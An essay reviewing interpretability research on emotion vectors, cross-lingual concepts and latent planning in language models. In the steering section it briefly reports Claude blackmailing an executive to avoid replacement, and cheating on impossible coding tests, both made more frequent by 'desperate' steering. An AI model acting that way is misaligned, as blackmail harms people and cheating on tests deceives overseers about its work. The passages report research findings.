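The five tokens that Claude's "surprised" vector would promote most through the unembedding are "incred", "shock", "stun", "stamm" and the Chinese character 震, which means "shake" and begins a common word for "shocked". "Incred" and "stamm" are presumably the beginnings of "incredulous" and "stammered". The vector is therefore not tied to the spelling of "surprised". But a vector that summarized the words that usually accompany surprise would also promote "shock" and "stammered", so the list doesn't show whether the vector represents the concept of surprise or an association between words.

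Gemma's "surprised" vector also raises the probability of "shock", along with emoji and a Tibetan letter. It lowers the probability of tokens including "afterwards" and "tomorrow", while Claude's lowers the probability of tokens including "tonight". Surprise may have little to do with plans for later, but Hollowell does not interpret these lists one by one.

Hollowell then ran 47,274 ordinary documents through Gemma and took the twenty with the strongest activation for each of the 171 vectors, 3,420 in all. Only 148 contained the word for the vector's emotion, and the activation peaked on that word in just nine of those (6.1 percent). The vectors therefore do not behave like detectors for words such as "surprised".

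The peaks also often fall on tokens that do not express the concept. For at least 52 percent of the vectors, the strongest activation fell on a numeral, punctuation mark, blank space or function word. Sometimes the numeral was part of an anonymised name, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed", so the passage was about the right emotion even though the token was not. Hollowell put 200 random directions through the same procedure, and they peaked on such tokens 66.0 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent for the emotion vectors. Some of the problem therefore comes from looking only at the most extreme activations of any direction.

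The results for surprise were among the less convincing. Most of the passages that most strongly activated Gemma's "surprised" and "desperate" vectors had no relevant emotional content. In these passages, the vectors activated on contractions such as "don't" and "couldn't" or on references to figures, and a patent for a combustion engine scored highly for both emotions. Vectors for related emotions also overlapped. Sixteen fear-related vectors shared so many of their strongest peaks that Hollowell describes them as behaving like a single detector of racing hearts. A model's 171 distinguishable vectors therefore need not correspond to 171 equally distinct concepts.

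Hollowell also tried the twelve messages that suggest an emotion. The intended emotion didn't have the strongest activation in any of them. After he subtracted each vector's average level, the intended emotion ranked in the top fifteen of 171 for every message, but he chose that method after the stricter test had failed and doesn't count the result as a finding. He had also measured at the end of the user's message, where even in Claude the vectors predict the reply's emotion less well than they do at the colon.

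These problems affect how to interpret the most appealing example from Sofroniew and colleagues. A user asks Claude to find the payment term in an attached contract, but nothing is attached. The "surprised" vector is barely active during the user's message, but becomes strongly active when the model's reasoning reaches "However", "I don't see" and "There's no file". Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the vector may respond broadly to violated assumptions.

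If so, it covers much more than gasps and dropped keys. It also doesn't measure surprisal, which was probably low at these tokens because the model wrote them itself and usually picks tokens it has given a high probability. But two of the three phrases are negations, and negations activated Gemma's vector in passages unrelated to surprise. A fair control would have the model write "I don't see a problem" about a contract that was attached. Without such a control, we can't tell from a single transcript whether the vector responded to the missing file or to the wording.

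### Changing the situation and keeping the words

The tests that best answer Barenholtz change what a text means while keeping nearly all its words. Sofroniew and colleagues used messages such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied only the number, from safe doses to dangerous ones. The emotion vectors' activations changed with the danger.

In a longer version, the user feels great, has no more pain and wants help getting more Tylenol. The user has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, so the two messages differ by a single digit. At that digit, the early layers show no systematic difference. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for the larger dose, especially just before the reply. The user is cheerful in both messages, so the vector must depend on what the number means in combination with the drug, rather than on the emotion the user expresses.

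Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't test this result. Changing one number hardly affects an average over a whole message, and a fixed vector for "8000" is the same whether the number refers to milligrams of Tylenol or metres of altitude. A sceptic could still suppose that the model has learned to associate large amounts of Tylenol with overdose warnings. That would also be an association, though a richer kind than any static embedding contains, because it joins a number, a unit and a drug.

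Another check compares a user who writes about feeling an emotion with one who uses the same emotion word to write about not feeling it. In the early layers, the matching vector is about equally active at that word in both cases. In the later layers, its activation stays high for the user who has the emotion and drops to nearly zero for the one who doesn't.

The researchers also wrote sixteen texts in which two people feel different emotions. Both emotion words appear in the same text, so averaging the words can't show who feels what. When the text later refers to one of the people, that person's emotion becomes active again in the later layers, while the other person's stays low. This is good evidence that the model connects an emotion with the right character, which understanding a story requires. But the texts name the emotions, so the result doesn't show that the model can infer an unnamed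 emotion and connect it with the right person.

Together, these tests rule out the simplest kind of lexical explanation for Claude. They are weaker evidence about surprise in particular, since the Tylenol example concerns fear.

### Steering, preferences and the lexicon

Barenholtz's baseline also doesn't apply to steering, because word vectors produce no behaviour to change. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude's stated preferences. They wrote descriptions of 64 activities and had the model choose between the activities in every pair, in both orders. From these choices they computed a score for each activity using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

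Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (r = −0.74). The researchers then added an emotion vector to the tokens of half the activities and left the others unchanged. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors they tested this way, a vector's earlier correlation with preference predicted how steering with it changed the scores (r = 0.85).

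In this test the model only writes "A" or "B", and neither letter has any special connection with "blissful", so making emotion words more probable would not by itself change the choice. But each added vector was half as long as a typical state of the model at that layer. Steering this strong gives weaker evidence about how the model normally works. The effects also run along a single scale from worse to better, so a shared component for "good" and "bad" might explain them without 35 separate concepts.

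Other experiments make that explanation less likely. In one, the model plays a company's AI assistant and finds out that the executive overseeing its replacement is having an affair. An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him 22 percent of the time. Steering it towards "desperate" at a strength of only 0.05 raised the rate to 72 percent, and steering it towards "calm" reduced the rate to zero. Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, though they should have had opposite effects if all that mattered was whether an emotion is good or bad.

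Barenholtz mentions a proposal by Lihao Sun and colleagues that emotion directions act through the lexicon. Steering could, for example, make emotion words more probable, and those the model writes would then influence the rest of its answer. This may well explain some of the changes in longer texts. In one transcript, a model steered away from "calm" writes in capital letters that it must choose between blackmail and death.

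The coding experiments are harder to explain by emotion words in the model's text. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate program could pass. As they raised the steering strength for "desperate" from −0.1 to 0.1, the share of attempts in which the model cheated rose from about 5 to about 70 percent. In one steered example, the model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate, so emotion words in the text can't have caused the change there.

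The lexicon could also affect the model's behavior inside the network, without the model writing any emotion words. Researchers could test this by removing the part of an emotion vector that directly raises the probability of emotion words, then steering with the rest. If steering still changed the model's choices and cheating, the effect would not depend on the part they removed. If the effect disappeared, that would strongly support the lexical account.

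Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, objects more generally that human writing already contains rich relations among emotion concepts, and that a model uses whatever it has learned from them to predict text. Steering can therefore change what the model writes without showing that the model has emotions of its own. This is a strong objection to attributing emotions to the model, but Zare accepts that the model has learned about emotion concepts and uses what it has learned.

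### An experiment for surprise

The most useful test would apply the method of the Tylenol messages to surprise. Suppose that in a set of stories, Mara expects either 2 or 40 guests, and either 2 or 40 arrive. She should be surprised only when the numbers differ. Neither number is surprising by itself, and the matching and mismatched stories use the same vocabulary.

A system that averages word vectors and reads off a score can't solve this. If s(a, b) is its score when Mara expects a guests and b arrive, then

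s(2, 2) + s(40, 40) = s(2, 40) + s(40, 2)

Since averaging ignores order, the two terms on the right are equal, and each is the average of the two on the left. If the stories in which Mara isn't surprised score 0.1 and 0.3, the stories in which she is surprised must both score 0.2. No choice of word vectors can make both surprised versions score higher than both unsurprised ones. A "surprised" vector that gave them higher scores would have to reflect a comparison between what she expected and what happened.

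A transformer might pass by learning a narrow rule that compares two numbers in one sentence. Researchers should therefore test the same vector, unadjusted, on other failed expectations, such as a parcel that contains the wrong colour of shoes or a man who has planned for rain and wakes to sunshine. They should also include dramatic but expected events, such as a demolition that goes to schedule, because stories about surprise tend to be dramatic.

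Even then, the vector might only encode the mismatch. Activation patching could show whether later layers use it. If they do, copying the vector's component from a story in which the numbers differ into one in which they match should make the model more likely to write that Mara hadn't expected so many guests. It should also make the model more likely to write that she might run out of chairs, which has little to do with the vocabulary of surprise. Positive results on all these tests would be much better evidence for a concept of surprise than another collection of stories without the word.

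### Representing surprise and being surprised

None of these experiments shows that a model feels surprise or any other emotion, as Sofroniew and colleagues state repeatedly. They use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour that resembles that of a person with an emotion and depends on an internal representation of the emotion concept. They leave open whether the model experiences anything.

Zare separates what an emotion feels like from what a state causes and how states relate to one another. Steering provides evidence about a state's effects, and the arrangement of the vectors about its relations to other states, but neither shows what anything feels like. A model can also represent fear and attribute it to a fictional character. Zare would look for evidence of the model's own emotions in states that track its own history and circumstances and aren't fully explained by the emotion concepts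 in its training text.

Zare also argues that an emotion can be appropriate or inappropriate but not accurate, because there is no fact for it to match. That may hold for a person's own emotion, but a judgment about someone else's emotion can be wrong, as when a model labels the Mara who organised her own party as surprised. This is one reason to distinguish the concept of surprise from the emotion, since some tests of the concept make no sense for the feeling.

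The vectors in Claude mostly track the emotion relevant to the current and upcoming words, so they don't behave much like a lasting emotion either. Claude uses the same kinds of representation for the user, the assistant and invented characters, with no sign of a set reserved for the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a separate probe to find an emotion that a speaker keeps throughout a conversation. It worked on dialogues like those in its training data, but on ordinary documents its activations were very weak, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content.

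A lasting state might still exist in a form that their methods miss. A person who hears bad news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, because something in the body and brain persists. A transformer can instead retrieve information about the bad news through attention whenever it becomes relevant, so the lack of a constant signal doesn't show that the model has lost information about the emotion.

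## One concept expressed in several languages

Barenholtz's word vectors could sort stories by emotion because the stories shared vocabulary, but stories in different languages share very little. The Finnish word for surprise, "yllätys", and one Chinese word for it, 惊讶, share almost no tokens with the English word. If a single internal state can lead a model to write any of these words, depending on the language of the text, the state can't represent just one of them.

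The state might still represent the English word, which the model uses as an intermediate step when processing other languages. Or it might reflect only that speakers of different languages use their words in similar patterns.

### Moving a concept between translation prompts

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 2 7B translates single words. Each prompt gives five words with their translations, then a sixth word and an opening quotation mark where its translation should go. If the sixth word is "cloud" and the output language is French, the model should write "nuage", which starts with the token "nu". Because a concept often has several translations, such as "magasin" and "boutique" for "shop", the researchers looked up all the translations in a multilingual dictionary and added the probabilities of their first tokens.

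They then ran the model on two prompts. One asked for "book" from German into Italian, and the other asked for "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the state at the final quotation mark of the "book" prompt into the same layer of the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time. The model's most probable output depended on which of its 32 layers received the copy:

| Layer of the copied state | Output | Meaning |
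|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "limone" | "lemon" in Italian |
| from about 16 to 31 | "libro" | "book" in Italian |

This pattern held on average over 200 pairs of prompts. The prompts that supplied the state covered 41 concepts, and those that received it covered 38.

"Limone" is not the correct answer to either prompt. It appears because by layer 12 the state at the quotation mark contains the output language but not yet the concept. The copied state switches the output to Italian, and later layers still get the concept "lemon" from the French word earlier in the prompt. The model may not determine the language before the concept in every task, since Dumas and colleagues mention a study of factual questions that found the opposite order. In either case, if the model stored the two as one inseparable unit at this position, copying the state could not change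 the language without changing the concept.

### Averaging over languages

This result leaves open how the model represents the word it has to translate. It might have a representation of "book" that is the same for every input language. Or it might have one state for the German word and another for the Spanish word, with a separate procedure for translating each into Chinese. Averaging can help to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the state for a word in language i is a shared part c plus a language part ℓᵢ. The average over k languages is then

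(1/k) Σᵢ (c + ℓᵢ) = c + (1/k) Σᵢ ℓᵢ

Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged, so the model should still be able to translate. If there were no shared part, the average would mix unrelated states, and translation should get worse.

For this test, Dumas and colleagues replaced the state at the last token of the word to be translated, at one layer and all later ones. When the new state came from a single German-to-Italian prompt for "book", the model answered the French-to-Chinese prompt for "lemon" with the Chinese word for "book", provided the replacement began no later than layer 15. When they instead used the average of states from five prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian input words, the probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging over different example words within one pair of languages brought no such improvement, so averaging alone doesn't explain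 the gain. Five other models, including Llama 2 70B and the deliberately multilingual Aya 23 8B, also improved with averages over languages.

The averaged states were also useful outside translation. When the researchers inserted them into a prompt that asks for definitions, the model wrote definitions about as close to the dictionary's as those it wrote when given the word itself, or closer.

In the main averaging test, the output language was Chinese and one of the five averaged states came from a prompt containing the Chinese word, so part of the improvement could come from that word. The test also can't show that the states were identical across languages, because averaging would remove small language-specific parts. It covers only easy cases, mostly things one can draw. Dumas and colleagues mention the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, as the kind of concept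 they didn't test.

### When shared concepts appear in training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the averaging test under stricter conditions and followed it through training. They used 26 saved versions of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model that its developers trained on about four trillion tokens, mostly in European languages. Their 256 pairs of concepts came from human translations and included abstract nouns. They counted a translation as correct only if the whole word was right, because "organ" and "organizer" can start with the same token. They also left English and both languages of the receiving prompt out of the average, which removes the problem with the Chinese word. (Cantonese stayed in when the output was Mandarin, so the results for English and Russian output are cleaner.)

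For most language pairs, from early in training, the model expressed a concept from the averaged state correctly at least as often as it translated the same concept normally. The first saved version had processed about 48 billion tokens, just over one percent of the total. The model did not yet translate well, and many of its first outputs were gibberish. This result means that as the model learned to translate, it was already using states shared across languages. Körner and colleagues found no sign of a long earlier period in which the model had a separate set of concepts for each language.

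Access to the shared states depended on the training data. The averaged states helped most when the output was in English, less when it was in Chinese, and least when it was in Russian, which made up 2 to 3 percent of the data. Translation of the rarer languages improved in the last tenth of training, when the developers added texts translated among many languages instead of mainly to and from English.

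To judge the quality of the shared states, native speakers classified the wrong answers. Near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "arrow" for "archer", outnumbered complete failures. A near miss suggests that the state contained the general meaning but not enough detail to identify the exact word. The model made more errors on rare words, and for French and Spanish input, the averaged states produced more errors on these words than normal translation did.

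Some of the apparent gains came from choosing a different valid meaning of an ambiguous word, not from translating better. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model normally translated it as "avocado", but with the averaged state it wrote "attorney", the answer the researchers had listed. Similarly, "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". The model also tended to copy the French "tour" into English unchanged, but with the averaged state it correctly wrote "tower".

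This is because the model never receives the word "avocat" in the patched run. Its state comes from words in other languages, such as the Spanish "abogado", that mean only "lawyer", so there is no ambiguity to resolve. There is also no "tour" to copy. The same effect may explain part of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found, since German nouns can be ambiguous too ("Bank" can mean a bank or a bench). That ambiguity doesn't undermine the main finding, because states from other languages still led the model to the right English word.

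### The opposite of "small"

A noun may need only one state shared across languages, but working out an opposite also requires the model to represent a relation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces the opposite of "small" when prompted in English, French and Chinese. They described the model's activity with sparse features and grouped features with similar roles. Some features respond to smallness, some to a request for an opposite, and some to the language of the text.

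Of the 27 features in the apparently multilingual groups, 20 were active for all three prompts. Only 10 of them remained in all three traced paths after the researchers removed the less influential features. The three computations therefore overlap a great deal but aren't identical.

The researchers changed each ingredient separately:

- **Operation.** They suppressed the features for opposites and inserted features for synonyms from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
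- **Operand.** At the word "small", "petit" or 小, they replaced the features for size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- **Language.** They replaced the early features that detect the language of the prompt. The model gave the opposite of "small" in the new language.

A feature that only recognised English words could not turn a French antonym into a French synonym. However, the interventions were strong. The synonym features needed six times their normal activation, and the output switched at about four times normal in each language. One important step, from the features for opposites to those for "large", also depends on where the model attends, and the method can't trace how that is determined. Because "small" and "large" are such a common pair, the result is only weak evidence of how the model handles rarer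 opposites.

To see how widespread the sharing is, Anthropic's researchers also compared the features active in a paragraph with those active in its translation. If A and B are the two sets of features, their overlap is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Translations overlapped more than unrelated paragraphs, mainly in the middle layers. The first and last layers were much more language-specific, which fits the evidence that early layers assemble words from their tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts.

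### Is the shared form English?

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to the Llama 2 models during similar translation tasks. When a model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, its middle layers decoded to "flower" before the last layers gave 花. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first 40. English dominated from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese only in the last ten. English made up 89.7 percent of the training data and Chinese 0.13 percent.

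Wendler and colleagues concluded that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English, rather than with English words, which would mean that the shared state is not a lexical form. The logit lens can make a state look more like an English word than it is, because it can only express states as tokens, and softmax exaggerates small differences between their scores. If a state gave "flower" a score of 9 and 花 a score of 7, "flower" would look more than seven times as probable (e² ≈ 7.4). The researchers also measured how closely the states in the middle layers align with the vectors for output tokens. On a scale where a typical token scores 100 percent, the states scored about 20 percent, so most of what they contain doesn't correspond to any word the model is about to write.

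How English the middle layers look also depends on the model and the method. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) found that the multilingual Aya-23-35B passed through English less than Gemma-2-27b did. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) examined the same internal states with several methods. The logit lens showed much more English than a method that compares each state with the typical states for each language. The tuned lens also showed less English than the logit lens, but it learns to predict the final output, so it might hide a real English stage.

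Activation patching avoids some of these problems. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took texts that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied states from the good run into the bad one. When the good run was a translation into English, copying its state at layer 16 switched most outputs to English, and a state from a different text worked equally well. Using a state from the same text helped only from layer 17 onward. When both translations had the same output language, a layer 17 state from the same text raised a score for similarity to a reference translation by 1.79 points, while a state from another text lowered it by 2.35. The model took until layer 24 to choose between languages other than English.

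This model's bias towards English is therefore largely the same for every text and separate from what the text is about. This looks more like a default output language than a translation of each word into English. Anthropic's researchers describe Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly, because its multilingual features for "large" act more directly on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages.

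Körner and colleagues' results are also evidence against the shared form being an English word. If the model had to pass through the English word, inserting a state taken while it copied that word should have worked best. For Chinese and Russian output, that state did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes did worse. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the average drew on dozens of language pairs and the English state on only one.

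The shared concepts may still favor one language. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) describes the shared space as built around whichever language dominates training, usually English. Such a bias would affect which distinctions the model draws. For example, Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and a model whose concepts follow English might treat the two as more alike than a Russian speaker would. But the model's concepts would still be distinct from words, as are those of a bilingual person who grew up speaking English.

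### What word statistics can align

Static word embeddings show that some similarity between languages is available without a transformer. Researchers can compute embeddings for English from English text and for German from German text, with no translations in either. The two sets of vectors turn out to have similar shapes, because words for the same things tend to have similar neighbours in both languages. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) describes earlier work that used 5,000 known word pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) to find a single linear map W from one language to the other:

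W = argmin Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

To translate a new word, one applies W to its vector and picks the word in the other language whose vector is closest in direction. The 2017 paper then showed how to find such a map without word pairs, using only the shapes of the two sets of vectors.

A sceptic can therefore say that a matching arrangement of words across languages is only more word statistics. That is a good reply to any study that merely finds a similar arrangement in a model's activations, but a weaker reply to patching. With static embeddings, researchers have to supply a map between the languages, because without it the vector for an English word means nothing among the German vectors. Dumas and colleagues fitted no map. They put a state from one language unchanged into a prompt in two others, and the model's later layers turned it into the right word, which shows that the model was already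 using a common format.

A program using aligned static embeddings would probably pass the averaging test too. It could average the vectors for "Buch", "libro" and "книга" and find that the nearest Chinese word is the one for "book". So the test by itself shows that the model has one usable state for a noun, but not that it can infer anything with that state. The definitions are stronger evidence, because the model has to put the state into other words. The antonym experiment is also stronger evidence, because "small" and "large" appear in much the same contexts and are hard to tell apart by the words around them, yet the model could apply "opposite of" and "synonym of" to the same adjective in three languages.

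These experiments used nouns and simple adjectives, and none tested surprise. A closer test would translate both versions of Mara's story, the surprise and the control, into Finnish, German and Chinese, and average the model's states for each version across the three languages. Researchers could then insert the difference between the two averages into a neutral English version and ask the model whether Mara had been expecting guests. If the answer changed to "no", the model would have used information from the other three languages to infer something that surprise implies, without any of the words for surprise.

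## Choosing a word before writing the tokens that lead to it

Premise 2 of the sceptical argument is that a language model outputs only tokens, one at a time. This doesn't show that the model considers only one token at a time, as a sceptic may assume, because a novelist who types one character at a time may already know how the sentence will end. Researchers call it latent planning when a model represents a later word before writing it, and that representation both causes the model to write the word and shapes the text leading up to it.

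### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Rhyming verse is useful for studying planning because the first line of a couplet limits how the second can end. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written a sensible line without planning its ending and looked for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that leads to it.

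When the researchers traced the sparse features that contributed to "rabbit", they found important ones at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted the last word. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" by activating features that are normally active before comparisons.

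Changing these features changed the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. They also suppressed both candidates and injected a "green" feature from another poem. This made "green" a likely ending even though it doesn't rhyme, but only when they steered at the line break.

The researchers then injected "green" or "rabbit" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The injection changed the earlier words in the line as well as the last one, adding a meadow for "green" to describe.

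Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes choose a rhyme without planning it. They also say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to publish. Their results show that the model can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

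### Why predicting a later word is not enough

Much of the earlier evidence for planning came from decoding, in which a probe reads a model's current state and predicts a token the model will write later. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give an example in which a probe could succeed without the model planning ahead. Suppose a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could learn to predict from the model's state at 4 that it will write 10 three steps later, even though the model only needs to add two to the last number each time.

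They therefore set two conditions for latent planning:

1. **Forward planning.** An internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to write it at some point after the next token.
2. **Backward planning.** The same representation causes the model to write text that makes the later word fit.

A model can meet the first condition without meeting the second. When it processes "Texas" in "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would write the token in between, "is", whatever the capital was.

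Hanna and Ameisen also rechecked a decoding result by Dong and colleagues. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the state at the end of the prompt. The probes did well on Llama 3 8B, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of a perfect 1. They then copied the state at that position, in every layer, from one story's prompt to another's. The model used the first story's animal in the second story in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and usually the second story's animal didn't change.

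The sentences leading up to the animals were no more specific. In one story, "a small, curious fox" could just as well have been a squirrel. The probes most likely detected features of the story that make a fox probable, and the model could still use the story to determine the animal when it reached that word.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on three models to predict tokens at various distances ahead in a general collection of ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that uses only how common each token is. Models might store plans in a form that linear probes can't detect, but the result doesn't support the idea that they routinely choose specific words a whole sentence ahead.

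### "An" before "accountant"

In English, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after it is likely to be "accountant". A model that ignored the later word would do better to write "a", which is more common.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. When the correct article was "a", models of every size got more than 80 percent right. When it was "an", the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always wrote "a". The 4 billion model did better, the 8 billion model did better still, and the 14 billion model got more than 80 percent right.

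The small models failed even though they could work out what came next. In a similar task, a prompt stated that there were 5 dogs and that 4 of them went away, and the model had to continue "Now there" with "is" or "are" and then the number. Given the correct verb, even the smallest models wrote the correct number. When they had to choose the verb themselves, small models wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", so they weren't using the number to choose the verb.

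In the 14-billion-parameter model, the features for "accountant" are active at the word "is", one token before the model writes "an". They activate other features that promote "an". To test this, the researchers set the features for the later word to zero in examples the models had got right, which lowered the probability of "an". In examples the models had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, which raised that probability sharply. Boosting the features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so these smaller models seem to have the same mechanism in a less reliable form. They had far fewer such features active when they failed than when they succeeded.

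Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because a model can write the more common article without knowing the next word. Removing randomly chosen features instead did harm only occasionally, and boosting them didn't help.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features raise the score of "an" directly at the unembedding, which could explain the result without any planning. When they changed these features while holding all others fixed, the effects became much weaker, and boosting the features did harm as often as good. Most of the influence must therefore pass through the features for the article. In another test, they steered models with the features for planned words in the middle of children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, so the features don't simply promote articles.

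The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, much as it treats "un", "h" and "appiness" as one. Writing "an" would then begin that word rather than prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", where the model is unlikely to treat "is 1" as a single unit.

The researchers found some support in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, as English does in "one loaf of bread". The right measure word depends on the noun. When they replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another, the measure word changed to match in up to 52 percent of cases. But they used only ten sentences, and about half of the effect remained when the features could act on the output only directly.

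These experiments are the clearest evidence that a model considers more than the next token. They test planning over the shortest possible distance, since the planned word comes immediately after the token it affects.

### Conflicting results on rhyme

Couplets require longer plans, and researchers who tested open models disagree about whether the models make them. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) conclude that all 23 models they tested use implicit planning, their name for latent planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Google's Gemma 2 2B and found only improvisation in its continuation, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The table adds the rhyme results of the other three studies.

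| Study | Models | What controls the rhyme before the second line begins | Does the second line lead towards the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for particular words at the line break, in about half the poems | Yes, in the published examples |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion weights | Features for sounds at the end of the first line, mainly in the 8 and 14 billion models | Seldom |
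| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion weights | The state at the first line's last word; in a few models also the state at the line break | Yes, more than chance |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, one couplet | Nothing that met their criteria | No |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion weights | The state at the first line's last word; the state at the line break only in Gemma 3 27B | Not tested |

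Some of the disagreement is about where to look for evidence that a model has chosen a word in advance. Maar and colleagues took the average state at the end of first lines in one rhyme family, such as those ending in "-ight", and subtracted the average for another family. They multiplied the resulting vector by 1.5 and added it at a single token at the end of a first line. In nearly all models, the second line then used the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes.

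But the state at the last word of the first line has to encode that word's sound. A model that picked a rhyme only on reaching the rhyming position would still use that state, so changing it would change the rhyme, just as changing the word in the prompt would. This result alone therefore doesn't show that the model chose a word in advance.

The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own. Ma and Rui patched states between pairs of first lines that differ in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". In Gemma 3 27B, copying the state at the line break changed the rhyme in 63 percent of cases at the best layer. It had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including Llama 3.1 70B, although probes could predict the coming rhyme from that state in the largest model of each family. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, but its results agree with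 those of Maar and colleagues more closely than the two groups' conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma 3 27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads account for about 90 percent of the effect at the line break. They bring information there from the rhyme word. This shows that the model moves the rhyme to the line break before it starts the next line and later uses it from there, but it doesn't show that the model has picked a particular word.

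### Does the line lead to its rhyme?

The studies by Hanna and Ameisen and by Maar and colleagues measured different things, and one found that lines seldom lead to their rhymes while the other found that they do. Both tested Qwen3 models, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

Hanna and Ameisen steered models towards a new rhyme by suppressing the features for the original sound and boosting those from another couplet. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters used the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, and the middle of the line changed as well. They then removed the last word and had the models fill it in again, still steered towards the new rhyme. The models produced that rhyme about as often after the original line as after the one written under steering, so the changes to the middle of the line had not made the rhyme more likely.

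Maar and colleagues removed the first line as well as the last word. Without the first line, there is nothing to rhyme with, so only the remaining words of the second line can suggest an ending. One such fragment was "And stood for years, enduring every", originally followed by "trick". In every model, the new last word belonged to the right rhyme family more often than chance, and steered lines did nearly as well as unsteered ones. When steered towards "-ight", Gemma 2 9B changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "golden" makes "light" a natural ending even without the first line.

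The measure used by Maar and colleagues can therefore detect a slight lean towards the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's measure is less sensitive to this, because a model that is steered and still has the first line in its context can produce a rhyme after many different lines. Both results can be right if second lines lean slightly towards their rhymes but models rarely depend on that lean.

The model may also begin to favor a rhyme only late in the line. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the model's predictions only near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen describe something similar in Qwen3. The model retrieves the rhyme sound only after features that signal an approaching line end make it attend back to the first line.

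Qwen3 14B occasionally activates a feature for a specific word a few tokens before writing it, such as "night" before "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen steered the model with such features in ordinary stories, it sometimes wrote a whole phrase that fit the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But only about 10 percent of its outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the preceding text to the word.

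Nainani and colleagues use the strictest definition, which requires a feature that promotes one specific later token. Suppressing that feature must change the next token and at least one token in between, and must remove the later token from the output. A model that had chosen a sound but not a word could fail this test. In Gemma 2 2B, features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, where information about the sound combined with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". This is good evidence of improvisation, but only for one couplet in a small model.

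### How far ahead, and after what training

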